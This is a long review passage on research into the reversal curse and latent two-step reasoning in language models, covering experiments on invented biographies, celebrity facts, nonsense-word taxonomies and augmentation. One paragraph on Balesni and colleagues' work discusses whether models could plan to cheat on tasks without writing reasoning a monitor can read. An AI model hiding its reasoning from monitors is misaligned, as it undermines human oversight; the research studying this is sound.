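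Results on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies show how specific the effect of reversal training is. Given all six attributes of a person, a model trained with word reversal never produced the full name but gave the surname 99% of the time. A model trained on reversals that kept names whole gave the full name 99% of the time but the surname alone only 0.3% of the time, because it had to write the first name before the surname. No kind of reversal training let a model recover a name from a birth date alone. In the reversed text the name follows all the other attributes, and Golovneva and colleagues think the model learns to predict it from all of them jointly. Kitouni and colleagues reached 68% on this task with variable masking, though with 10,000 people instead of 100,000. Their method may have worked because random masking sometimes hides nearly everything except the date.

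On reversed questions about the name-first celebrities, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters went from 0% to 90% with names kept whole and to 99% with random segments of up to 25 tokens. On the description-first celebrities, keeping names whole reached only 6%, but random segments reached 70% because they were long enough to keep many descriptions intact. These scores count an answer as correct if it appears anywhere in the first 64 tokens, which is more lenient than the exact match Berglund and colleagues used.

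Reverse training doubles the number of tokens to process for each text. Golovneva and colleagues measured the effect of this by pretraining models with 1.4 billion parameters. A model trained on a trillion tokens both forwards and in reversed random segments averaged 48.8% on nine standard benchmarks. A model trained with the same amount of computation on two trillion forward tokens averaged 49.4%, and one trained only on the original trillion forwards averaged 47.5%. So reversal slightly lowers performance when computing power is the limit, but improves it when the supply of text is the limit.

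One of their ablations matters more for the test than any of the successes. They fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way on facts about the name-first celebrities, using a model whose pretraining had included a trillion reversed tokens. It scored 0% on the reversed questions. The reversed pretraining had not taught it to reverse a new fact, and it needed a reversed copy of the fact itself. Similarly, in the toy table, reversing telk and vorps did not help with gruds.

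### Open questions and multiple choice

All of these experiments required the model to produce the answer. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, also let it choose. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the two one-way celebrity subsets, computing the loss over the whole document, which avoids Mayne's complaint about prompts and completions. They then asked about every celebrity in both directions, once as an open question and once with four options taken from the same subset. These are the results for Llama-2 13B:

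| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| name first | name | 95.6% | 66.8% |
| name first | description | 2.2% | 70.3% |
| description first | description | 91.0% | 27.8% |
| description first | name | 5.7% | 25.5% |

The open scores measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the response, so a score of 2.2% may not reflect any correct names. The other five models and two more with 70 billion weights showed the same pattern.

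After name-first training, a model that cannot say who directed "A Journey Through Time" can usually pick Daphne Barrington from a list. Lin and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that models do not understand that A and B are the same, and they attribute the failure to poor backward recall instead. Their explanation about recall is convincing, but a model doesn't need to understand that A and B are the same to choose the right option. With the names in the prompt, it can work forwards from each one, as it could in the toy test if gruds and telk were printed as options. Their next experiment supports this reading. When they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 82% to 97% of these cases.

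After training on description-first facts, the model can say that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", yet it does little better than chance when his name is one of four options. Lin and colleagues argue that models tend to start from names when names are available, and that after description-first training, starting from a name doesn't help the model recall the description. In one example, the model wrongly wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the symphony and then chose him. They also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the answer, and found that names had more influence than descriptions in the middle and later layers. This tendency may come from pretraining. In a sample of English Wikipedia, 77% of the sentences that contained a person's name had it in the subject.

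This failure is also evidence against a simpler explanation of the successes, that models give whichever name appeared near the description in training. Hawthorne appeared with his symphony as often as Barrington did with her film, so learning only which names and descriptions appeared together should have helped equally in both cases.

Lin and colleagues could not remove the habit through training. Extending training from 3 passes over the data to 20 did not help, and practice questions about other description-first celebrities improved answers only about those celebrities. BICO raised accuracy on open-ended reversed questions about the name-first facts to about 90%, but left multiple-choice accuracy on the description-first facts at 24% to 33%. Still, the habit may be less rigid than these results suggest. When the question gave the description, having the models write down a fact first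 raised the accuracy of three of the four from under 30% to between 42% and 48%, although Lin and colleagues emphasise that the models still did better on the name-first facts.

An open question therefore tests whether the model can retrieve the source from the target alone, while multiple choice tests whether it can check a source it is given. Hawthorne's case also shows that failing at multiple choice does not mean the fact is missing. The open question is the better test of reversal.

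### What has to stay held out

In Berglund and colleagues' tests, a correct name in answer to a reversed question would have been good evidence of inference, because the training texts never gave the description before the name. If the training texts include a reversed copy of the fact, the model may be recalling it instead. Lv and colleagues chose not to compare BICO with a rival method that trains on reordered sentences, because they thought the reordering might leak the test answers.

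Their own method, BICO, is open to a version of the same objection. It adds no reversed sentences, but every time it blanks out part of a name, the model is trained to predict the name from the description. Someone who searched the training texts for the reversed fact would not find it and might wrongly conclude that the model had inferred it. Checking whether a reversal was held out therefore means looking at what the model had to predict during training as well as at the texts. This matters when the score is supposed to show that the model can draw a conclusion, but not when the goal is only a model that answers in both directions.

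Practice questions can also leak answers. In WikiReversal, the models trained on all the passages and on 80% of the questions, to learn the format. Kitouni and colleagues first kept the forward and backward questions about a fact together, in either the training set or the test set, and variable masking scored 11% forwards and 7.9% backwards. When they split the two kinds of question independently, the scores rose to 66% and 46%. The independent split meant that "Who was born in Laurino?" could be a test question while "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" was in the training set with its answer. Both questions about a fact therefore have to be held out together.

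Reversals of other facts can and probably should stay in the training set, because a model could learn the general rule from them. But the test then needs some relations that do not reverse, or a model could pass by swapping everything, as BERT did in 2020. Kitouni and colleagues built such a check from chains of three entities, A to B to C, where the model had to say what comes after B and what comes before it. A model trained on text with the entities in reverse order, and no marker to show this, got only about half of the questions right. In 44% of cases it wrongly treated the relation as running both ways. Adding markers around the reversed text eliminated these errors, and variable masking did not produce them.

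## 2024 to 2026: Two-step questions answered without written reasoning

A model can often answer a two-step question without joining the two facts, even if no training text states the conclusion. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the 1984 Games, so the year links the two facts. But Johansson is American, and her name appears near "United States" in many texts, so a model can answer correctly by naming the country it associates with her. It can also answer correctly by ignoring her and naming the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

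*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) calls the first of these a subject-object shortcut and the second a relation-object shortcut. Its test excludes both as far as possible. The models had to answer immediately, without writing "1984" first.

### Filtering out the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database, and looked for pairs of well-known facts that hardly anyone would combine in writing. They dropped cases where a name reveals the bridge, as "University of Washington" reveals the country. They also dropped cases where a simpler relation leads to the same answer, which rules out the Johansson question because she was also born in the United States.

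To reduce the chance that models had seen a question's source and answer together, the researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and removed every question whose source and answer appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 of about 100,000 candidate questions. They could not search the private training data of models such as GPT-4o, but when they extended the check to the whole web with Google Search, scores on some types of question remained high.

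The other shortcut varies by model, so they tested each model for it. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with the person's name removed, and again with the whole description of the bridge removed. If the model still answered correctly, they dropped the question for that model because it had probably guessed. They also dropped answers in which the model wrote out the bridge. A model's score is the share it got right of the remaining questions for which it knew both single facts.

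| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| all | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 92.8% on the full set.

The overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions. Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and countries in only 166, because the co-occurrence filter removed far more of some types than others. The same models would have scored above 40% on a set with equal numbers of both, so 8% is a poor measure of how often they can join two facts. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on country questions because facts about countries often appear together, or already combined, in pretraining data. If so, even this filter may leave in some questions that pretraining made easier, since it checks only whether the source and the answer appear together.

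The models scored about three times as high on a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but no filtering. Yang and colleagues also checked an older dataset, *Compositional Celebrities*, against a single public corpus. For 85% of its questions, at least one document contained both the source and the answer. This was true of all the questions about the capital of a celebrity's country.

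The cleanest evidence that a model can join natural facts comes from OLMo 7B, a small model. Its developers published all its training data, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the source and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They tested the model on 110 questions at 557 saved stages of pretraining. It answered only 13 correctly at any stage, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the two single facts first, as one would expect if it was combining them.

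### Newer models on natural facts

Later models do much better. In tests from January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

These questions link facts through numbers to avoid shortcuts. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon. A model that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score below 5%.

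The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 were helped by filler, a count from 1 to 300 that the prompt included after the question. The numbers have nothing to do with the question, but each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. The Gemini figures are a little less certain because Google provides no way to switch off that model's reasoning. The tests instead started the model's answer for it and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning took place without appearing in the response.

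Models are much better at looking up several facts separately than at using one fact to look up another. Claude Opus 4.5 got 86% of questions right when it had to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers, it got 7%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may well do better, though Opus 4.5 did worse on the two-step questions than the older Opus 4.

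### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues tested whether a model can combine facts it has just learned in fine-tuning, which success with natural facts doesn't show. They invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, who was born in Showing. For each chain they wrote a question about the spouse, a question about the city, and a two-step question with two versions of the answer, one with reasoning and one without. Every item had thirty wordings.

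The training data included all of this for 450 of the chains, so that the models had examples of facts being joined. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the two-step questions were used as the test. The training data contained 68,580 examples in total.

All four fine-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-step questions when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they scored at chance, and Llama and Qwen assigned the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

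The models had probably not just memorised strings, because they succeeded on the two-step questions when they reasoned in writing. The recall questions alone could not show this, because they had the same wording as in training.

Balesni and colleagues tried leaving out the training examples with written reasoning, and then all the two-step examples. Llama got worse at answering with written reasoning, but without it, accuracy stayed at chance in every case.

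A transformer passes its input through a series of layers, so it has to find Hay in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up Hay's birth city. If facts ended up in random layers and their order were the only obstacle, the model should still answer about half of the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues then trained the spouse facts into the early layers and the city facts into later ones, but the score stayed at zero. In another experiment, they trained the model to represent the bridge internally while it read a two-step question, and it learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

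Llama did answer some two-step questions without written reasoning when both facts had appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as a success at latent reasoning, but it may be the same co-occurrence shortcut that Yang and colleagues filtered out. Training on "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing" makes the model more likely to produce "Showing" in a text that mentions Russ. Balesni and colleagues also suggest this explanation. When they put facts about ten other couples between the two sentences, accuracy fell to chance, although the right city remained somewhat more probable than a random one.

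Llama also had some success when the facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts from ten other chains. This is better evidence that the model can join facts, but the model didn't have to retrieve them from its weights.

### One invented fact and one natural one

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, concluded from these failures that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning". They suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation, like the reversal curse. As further evidence, they cited tests of nine large models on real facts. Without written reasoning, the models got nothing right in more than half of the question categories.

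They later added an experiment that changed the conclusion. They gave fictional people real attributes, for example by training Llama 3 8B on the statement that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which the model could answer only by combining the new fact with a fact from pretraining. They made 17 such datasets of around 20 facts each and fine-tuned a separate model on each.

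The models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. Without written reasoning, they answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions that combined an invented fact with a natural one, and almost none when both facts were invented. If recall of the two facts is independent, a model would recall both about 64% of the time (0.99 × 0.65), so it combined them in perhaps a third of those cases. Scores varied a lot between categories, but co-occurrence can't explain the result, because no pretraining text mentions Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and the fine-tuning texts about her never mention who created Scala.

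Balesni and colleagues then changed the title to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and the paper now describes models as "undeniably capable" of such reasoning. It also warns that tests on real facts may overestimate this ability because models memorised the answers, while tests on invented facts may underestimate it because the experiment differs too much from ordinary training. The revised conclusion is better supported than the original, but it is easy to overstate, since the models still failed most of the time in the new experiment and all of the time in the old one.

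Balesni and colleagues care about this question because it affects how well people can oversee AI agents by reading their written reasoning. A model that couldn't join even two facts without writing would probably have to write down any complicated plan, where a monitor could read it. In the 2024 version, they suggested that this limitation might make agents easier to oversee and hidden goals less dangerous. The later version no longer relies on this argument. They note that a model planning to cheat on a task might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, and that joining those facts is easier than retrieving trivia from the weights. They now recommend a more direct test, in which agents attempt realistic tasks while another model monitors their reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

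### Facts kept out of every trained combination

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one natural fact makes such a difference. They ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the use of paraphrases. A likely explanation comes from an earlier paper, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), in which Wang, Yue and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch.

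The experiment used 2,000 invented entities, each with 20 random facts linking it to others, for a total of 40,000 facts. The model was trained on every fact individually and on about 274,000 two-step conclusions, each of which joined two facts. These conclusions drew on only 95% of the facts, so the model never saw the other 5% used in a conclusion during training.

Wang and colleagues could then ask two kinds of held-out question. In-distribution questions joined two facts from the 95% in combinations the model had not seen. Out-of-distribution questions joined two of the set-aside facts. A model that had learned a general rule for joining facts should answer both kinds correctly, because it had learned all the single facts equally well.

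After 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly but got at most 9% of the in-distribution questions right. Wang and colleagues kept training for about fifty times as long, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. Accuracy on out-of-distribution questions stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

The number of trained conclusions per fact determined how quickly the model improved. The main run used 7.2 per fact. With 18, the model reached 96.7% on in-distribution questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so it no longer needed the extra training. Adding entities without changing the ratio did not help. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, even the demonstrated chains had only one two-step conclusion for every two facts, and the model went through the data once. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge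 that this ratio may have been too low to make the model learn to join facts instead of memorising the conclusions.

Wang and colleagues attribute the zero score to where the model stores facts. The model retrieves the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, but training stores a fact in the upper layers only if the training data includes a conclusion that uses that fact as its second step.

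This would also explain the results with one natural fact. The invented fact about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was always the first step, and a fact learned on its own is enough for that step. The second step was a fact about Scala, which pretraining texts may well have used as a second step. When both facts were invented, "Hay was born in Showing" had to be the second step, but it had never been one in training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this account. Its models generalised reliably when the second fact followed the training distribution and always failed when it did not. Balesni and colleagues put the invented fact first in all their mixed questions, so a good test would be to put it second, where the explanation predicts many more failures.

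On questions that compare two entities, Wang and colleagues' models did generalise to set-aside facts. A comparison also needs two facts, but the model can look up each without knowing the other. The same difference may explain why Opus 4.5 could add two natural facts much more easily than it could use their sum to find a third.

If a model needs a fact to be available in two places to join facts without writing, doing so should use more of its limited capacity. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measured how much transformers could store, and its results suggest that they have to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions immediately, but only once if they can write out the reasoning. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two to four steps. The amount of training data the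 models needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

Transformers can score above zero on out-of-distribution questions. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) got them to answer such questions in synthetic settings by adding training examples that map each bridge to itself. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) changed the form in which fine-tuning presents facts, and the learned facts then combined more often than natural ones.

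### People kept out of every trained combination

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, set aside people instead of facts. They took the kind of biographies Allen-Zhu and Li had invented for 100,000 people and gave each person one friend and one enemy. They then split the people into two groups of 50,000, with each person's friend and enemy in the same group as that person.

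Small models then learned everyone's biography in pretraining. For the exposed group, Karmim and colleagues usually added texts that combined two facts. Some of these named the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") and others left it out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). They tried nine mixtures of added text, some in ordinary English and some in a structured notation. They then fine-tuned each model on two-step questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested it on questions about the remaining quarter and the unexposed group.

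With no added text, the models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions and about 1% of two-step questions. The best mixture raised the two-step score to 76% for exposed people whose questions had not been in the fine-tuning data. For unexposed people, no mixture raised it above 2%.

The 76% is probably not evidence of joining facts, because the model may have remembered the answers. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but the added pretraining texts were about the same people and had the same form. For example, "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" answers the two-step question about him. Texts that named the bridge should have helped a model that joins facts, but adding only those texts left the score at 2%. Accuracy on three-step questions also stayed at chance, even for exposed people.

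In Karmim and colleagues' best condition, the model got 60% of the two-step questions right when it knew both single facts, compared with 76% overall. A model that joined facts should do better when it knows both, so this also suggests that the model was not joining them. The researchers conclude that the added texts created associations about particular people and not a method that the model could reuse.

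The failure on unexposed people is more informative. It matches the zero that Wang and colleagues found and occurred in ordinary English as well as in symbols. In several mixtures the models still answered around 80% of single-fact questions about these people, so recall was not the main problem. Karmim and colleagues conclude that models must be exposed to combined facts in pretraining to answer two-step questions without written reasoning.

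That can't be true of everyone a question mentions, because Llama answered some questions about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who appeared in no combined fact. But the bridge in those questions was Scala, which pretraining covers well. In the biographies, the friends of unexposed people were also unexposed, so the experiment can't show whether the source needs exposure or only the bridge. A third group of unexposed people with exposed friends would show which. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 124 million weights in the main experiments. Without added text, models up to six times that size did no better.

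### True and false conclusions from the same mechanism

Besides reaching a right answer without joining the facts, a model may join facts that don't belong together. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion weights on facts about fictional people. If the training texts state that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris, the model answers that Raul speaks French. If the texts instead state that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, the model tends to conclude that Raul codes in Java.

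Each dataset had five such pairings. One dataset matched cities with their real languages, and the other four used arbitrary pairings: cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with kinds of music. The training data included both halves of the pairing for a fifth of the people, as few as four per pairing, and only the first half for the rest. Huang and colleagues then ranked the possible answers by probability and recorded the rank of the one that fitted the pattern, counting from zero.

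For real city-language pairs, the average position was between 0.00 and 0.13, so the models nearly always put the right language first. A model that guessed among the five possible conclusions would average 2. On the arbitrary pairings, the models did better than guessing in 17 of 20 cases, though often only slightly. The clearest exception was Qwen-2-7B, which averaged 4.55 when the cities had the wrong languages. Knowledge from pretraining evidently helps when it agrees with the pattern and may interfere when it doesn't.

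Huang and colleagues explain the result with a proof about a one-layer transformer. Training it favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be small when the rows resemble one another. A table with a row each for Alice and Raul, and a column each for Paris and French, gives the idea. A 1 marks a learned fact, and x is the missing entry for Raul and French:

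$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|M\|_* = \sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2\,|x - 1|}$$

The norm is about 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1. Copying Alice's row therefore completes the table with the smallest norm, and the calculation is the same if the second column is Java. The effect depends on keeping two of the model's weight matrices separate. When Huang and colleagues merged them, as theorists often do for convenience, the model could no longer draw either kind of conclusion. This is because training the merged model favours a small sum of squares, here 3 + x², which is lowest when x stays at 0.

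"Hallucination" is a slightly harsh word for the Java answer, because if every Parisian in the training texts codes in Java, it is reasonable to expect the same of the next one. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the facts. Strictly speaking, the one about French doesn't either, since people can live in Paris without speaking it. A model that completes patterns this way would score well on a test of only valid conclusions, as would the BERT model that reversed almost everything.

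## 2025: A nonsense-word taxonomy and the comparison with facts in the prompt

Most of the invented facts in these tests were unrelated to each other. Learning who directed one film does not help anyone work out who composed a symphony. Ordinary knowledge is more connected, and someone who hears that otters are mammals can infer a good deal about otters. In May 2025 Lampinen and colleagues tested a model on invented facts that were connected in this way. They also asked the same questions with the facts in the prompt, to compare what a model can do with facts it has just read with what it can do with facts learned in fine-tuning.

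### From a real hierarchy to nonsense articles

They started with 110 real categories of animals and objects, arranged in a tree. Each category has one to six properties of its own and inherits the properties of the categories above it. Cognitive scientists have used trees like this to study how people learn about categories.

Lampinen and colleagues replaced every noun, adjective and verb with a nonsense word to rule out help from pretraining. "Dogs" became "gruds", "mammals" became "abmes", and "warm-blooded" became "rony".

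They assembled the facts into 2,200 short articles of 4 to 20 sentences, loosely in the style of Wikipedia and with varied formatting. They added some questions with answers so that fine-tuning on articles would not make the model worse at answering questions. Every fact needed to answer a test question appears in at least one article, and some appear in several.

A small branch of such a tree might contain these training lines. The meanings of telk, vorps, zept and bolps are only illustrative.

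1. Gruds are a type of abmes. (Dogs are mammals.)
2. Abmes are rony. (Mammals are warm-blooded.)
3. Bolps are a type of abmes. (Otters are mammals.)
4. Telk are a type of vorps. (Eagles are birds.)
5. Vorps are zept. (Birds are winged.)

The test questions fall into four groups, which Lampinen and colleagues call splits:

| Split | Correct statement | Lines needed | Wrong option | True instead of |
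|---|---|---|---|---|
| rephrasing | gruds belong to the abmes | 1 | vorps | telk |
| reversal | abmes include gruds | 1 | telk | vorps |
| syllogism | gruds are rony | 1 and 2 | zept | telk |
| category holdout | bolps are rony | 3 and 2 | zept | telk |

The real test had three wrong options per question, so a guesser would score 25%. The rephrasings serve as the recall questions.

The last two rows need the same inference, but the category holdout is harder. The articles may contain several other facts about gruds, such as what they eat or what sound they make. If other rony creatures share these properties, the model has extra hints that gruds are rony too. For a held-out category, the articles state only its parent category, so line 3 is all they contain about bolps. The questions then cover everything that follows from that fact.

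### The smaller sets

In the taxonomy, many facts are relevant to each question. Lampinen and colleagues also built two sets of independent examples by adapting their own earlier reasoning tests.

One set has 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", built from 28 comparison words. Each comparison appears in ten training examples, each with a different opening, such as "Did you know that". At test time, the model has to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". A model that favoured the wording it had seen in training would wrongly choose "more dangerous".

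The other set has 69 syllogisms. One training example states that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. The test then names yomp and troff and scores six statements about them:

| Statement | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| all troff are yomp | yes (the correct answer) |
| some troff are yomp | only if there are any troff |
| no troff are yomp | no |
| all yomp are troff | no |
| some yomp are troff | only if there are any troff |
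| no yomp are troff | no |

A model can beat the chance level of one in six without reasoning logically. Both premises begin with "all", so a model that just repeated that word would narrow the six statements to two and get questions like this right half the time. The sets are also so small that, if each syllogism supplies one question, luck alone will produce scores from about 8% to 25%.

Lampinen and colleagues also reused the name-first and two-way groups of fictional celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. Given a description from the name-first group, the model had to pick the right name out of four.

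### Four conditions

In the main experiments, Lampinen and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash under four conditions: without any of the invented facts, after ordinary fine-tuning, with the training texts in its prompt, and after fine-tuning on an enlarged set of texts. They scored every answer by likelihood.

Lampinen and colleagues enlarged the training texts by having a language model write out things that follow from them, a method they call augmentation. They used two kinds of prompt. A local prompt supplied one sentence and asked for rephrasings and inferences, including reversals. A global prompt supplied the entire training set and one document, and asked for everything that followed from the document in light of the rest. For an article about gruds, the global prompt could produce "gruds are rony" even if only another article mentioned that abmes are rony. The researchers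 added the model's output to the original texts before fine-tuning.

Before any training, the model scored near chance on the celebrities, the comparisons and the simple syllogisms. The other three conditions compare as follows:

| Questions | Facts in the prompt, against ordinary fine-tuning | Augmented fine-tuning, against ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| celebrities, reversed | nearly perfect, against near zero | about as high as with the prompt |
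| nonsense comparisons, reversed | somewhat better | much better |
| simple syllogisms | much better | better still |
| taxonomy, rephrasings | slightly better | better |
| taxonomy, reversals | much better | much better |
| taxonomy, syllogisms | much better | better |
| taxonomy, category holdouts | hardly better | still weak |

Ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on some tests, but it scored above chance on the simple syllogisms and, more surprisingly, on the taxonomy's reversals. Berglund and colleagues had not found above-chance performance on reversals of isolated facts.

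### What the in-context baseline establishes

With the celebrity facts in its prompt, the model answered nearly all the questions correctly, but after fine-tuning it scored near zero on the same questions. The low score therefore can't be due to missing information in the texts, unintelligible rewording of the questions or a wrong answer key. The difficulty must lie in what fine-tuning does with the facts.

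This argument works only where the in-context baseline is high. On the category holdouts, having the facts in the prompt hardly helped, so a low score there is poor evidence of a fault in fine-tuning. The baseline also depends on the model. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the taxonomy experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, it did worse on some splits, including syllogisms, with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who had tested only the smaller model might have concluded that fine-tuning was the better way to teach syllogisms.

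The two conditions also did not always have the same facts available. Models get worse at using a prompt as it grows, and the articles repeat themselves, so for the largest datasets Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt. For the taxonomy, that would be 275 of the 2,200 articles. If n articles state a fact, the chance that at least one of them is in the prompt is roughly

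$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^n$$

The chance that the prompt contains a given fact is 12.5% for a fact in one article, 49% for a fact in five and 74% for a fact in ten. A syllogism needs two facts. If ten different articles state each of them, both facts are in the prompt only about 54% of the time.

Sampling therefore probably handicapped the in-context condition, which makes its lead on reversals and syllogisms more impressive. Using every article would have avoided this but brought back the trouble with long prompts. The sampling may also explain some of the poor results on category holdouts, because everything about bolps depends on line 3, which the prompt will often lack if few articles contain it. Scoring only the questions whose facts were in the prompt would show how much the sampling matters.

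### What augmentation adds

Augmented fine-tuning often beat the in-context baseline, even though the added inferences came from a model with the facts in its prompt. But that model could write at length about one document at a time, whereas the baseline model had to score the answers without writing anything first. Lampinen and colleagues compare augmentation to what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls learning by thinking. Working through the texts makes their implied conclusions explicit without adding new information.

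How Lampinen and colleagues divided the texts also mattered. An augmented document may state the same fact in several ways. Once the model has read "gruds are a type of abmes", it can easily predict the end of "gruds belong to the abmes" from the earlier sentence, so training on the later one barely changes the weights. They avoided this by making every sentence a separate training example, which consistently helped after augmentation. Splitting sometimes hurt ordinary fine-tuning, so they left the taxonomy articles whole there to give that method the best chance.

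They also compared the prompts. Every kind of augmentation improved on having none, and the global prompt generally did best, though not by much.

Augmentation clearly works as a way of giving a model usable knowledge. Lampinen told VentureBeat that if a company's documents describe "XYZ" as an internal tool for analysing data, augmentation could help the model name XYZ when staff ask which data analysis tools exist. Augmentation makes fine-tuning more expensive, but Lampinen pointed out that over many uses it costs less than putting all the documents in the prompt every time.

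The augmented scores are much weaker evidence that a model can infer, for the same reason as the scores after reverse training. The local prompt includes a worked example that turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". If the augmenting model reverses every training sentence this way, it will write out many of the held-out answers, and the fine-tuned model will only have to recall them. Chaudhry and colleagues later suspected that the same method had reproduced some of their test questions exactly.

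A preliminary experiment on procedures instead of facts suggests another way to improve generalisation. Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation on formulas, a little like taking a derivative, in which sin(x) becomes meep(x) and 35 to the power x becomes x to the power 35. They trained the model on some combinations of formulas and tested it on others. With eight training examples, the model did better if each answer began with a remark on the kinds of formula involved. Putting the remark after the answer did not bring the same improvement. The remark may therefore have helped mainly as reasoning written before the answer, and not by changing what the model had learned.

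### Names the model had practised

On the celebrity questions, ordinary fine-tuning scored below chance because the model always favoured names from the two-way group, which had sometimes followed descriptions in training. The right answer was always a name from the name-first group, which had appeared only at the start of a sentence, before any description.

A rough calculation shows how low this can push the score. Suppose half of all the celebrities have practised names, and the three wrong options are random. At least one practised name will then be among the options seven times in eight, and the model will choose it. In the remaining eighth of cases it has to guess among four names, so its expected score is

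$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 3\%$$

A model could score 3% in this way even if it had learned nothing about which description belongs to whom. It could also score 3% if it had learned a weak link from each description to the right name but had a stronger preference for practised names. The score therefore shows that any such link is weak, but doesn't rule one out.

The taxonomy may have a milder form of this problem, because the model may have practised writing a wrong option such as "telk" after "include" but never "gruds". This would lower the reversal scores after ordinary fine-tuning without affecting the in-context baseline in the same way. Chaudhry and colleagues dealt with the bias in the celebrity data by also training their model to produce the names without a preceding description.

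### Right answers by association

Association can also raise scores. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it explains why ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on the taxonomy's reversals.

In their example, a model learns "birds include eagles" and has to complete the reversal, "eagles are a type of …". The training texts also state that eagles have wings. Suppose they also state that hawks have wings and are a type of bird. A model that treats similar things alike can then give eagles the same parent category as hawks because both have wings, without using the fact that birds include eagles. This inference is invalid, because bats have wings too, but it will usually give the right answer in an orderly tree of categories. It resembles the shortcut that may have helped BERT with its groups of planes and cars.

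Above-chance accuracy on reversals in the taxonomy is therefore consistent with the reversal curse. It shows that a model can often answer a reversed question by using related facts, which is useful in practice because most real facts are connected to others. But a test of reversal itself needs questions that no other facts help to answer, which Chaudhry and colleagues later classed separately as strict reversals.

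As in the toy test, syllogisms with "all" have the same weakness, but those with "some" do not. Some doctors are women and some women are plumbers, but it does not follow that some doctors are plumbers. A model that only associates would do badly on most forms of syllogism, and Lampinen and colleagues think this may be why putting the facts in the prompt helped so much on their simple syllogisms.

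They name several limits of their study. The nonsense words may interfere with reasoning, as happened when such words replaced the celebrities' names. Fine-tuning might make the words more familiar, which would give augmented fine-tuning an unfair advantage over the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning would benefit too, so they think the true gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the prompt is, if anything, larger than the one they measured. Their main experiments also used a single model, and they did not test models trained to reason at length. They consider it reasonable to expect similar results in other models, because other researchers have found the reversal curse, and successful reversal in the prompt, in many models. That evidence supports their expectation well for reversals, but there was less earlier evidence about inherited properties in a large taxonomy.

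### Rats, mazes and latent learning

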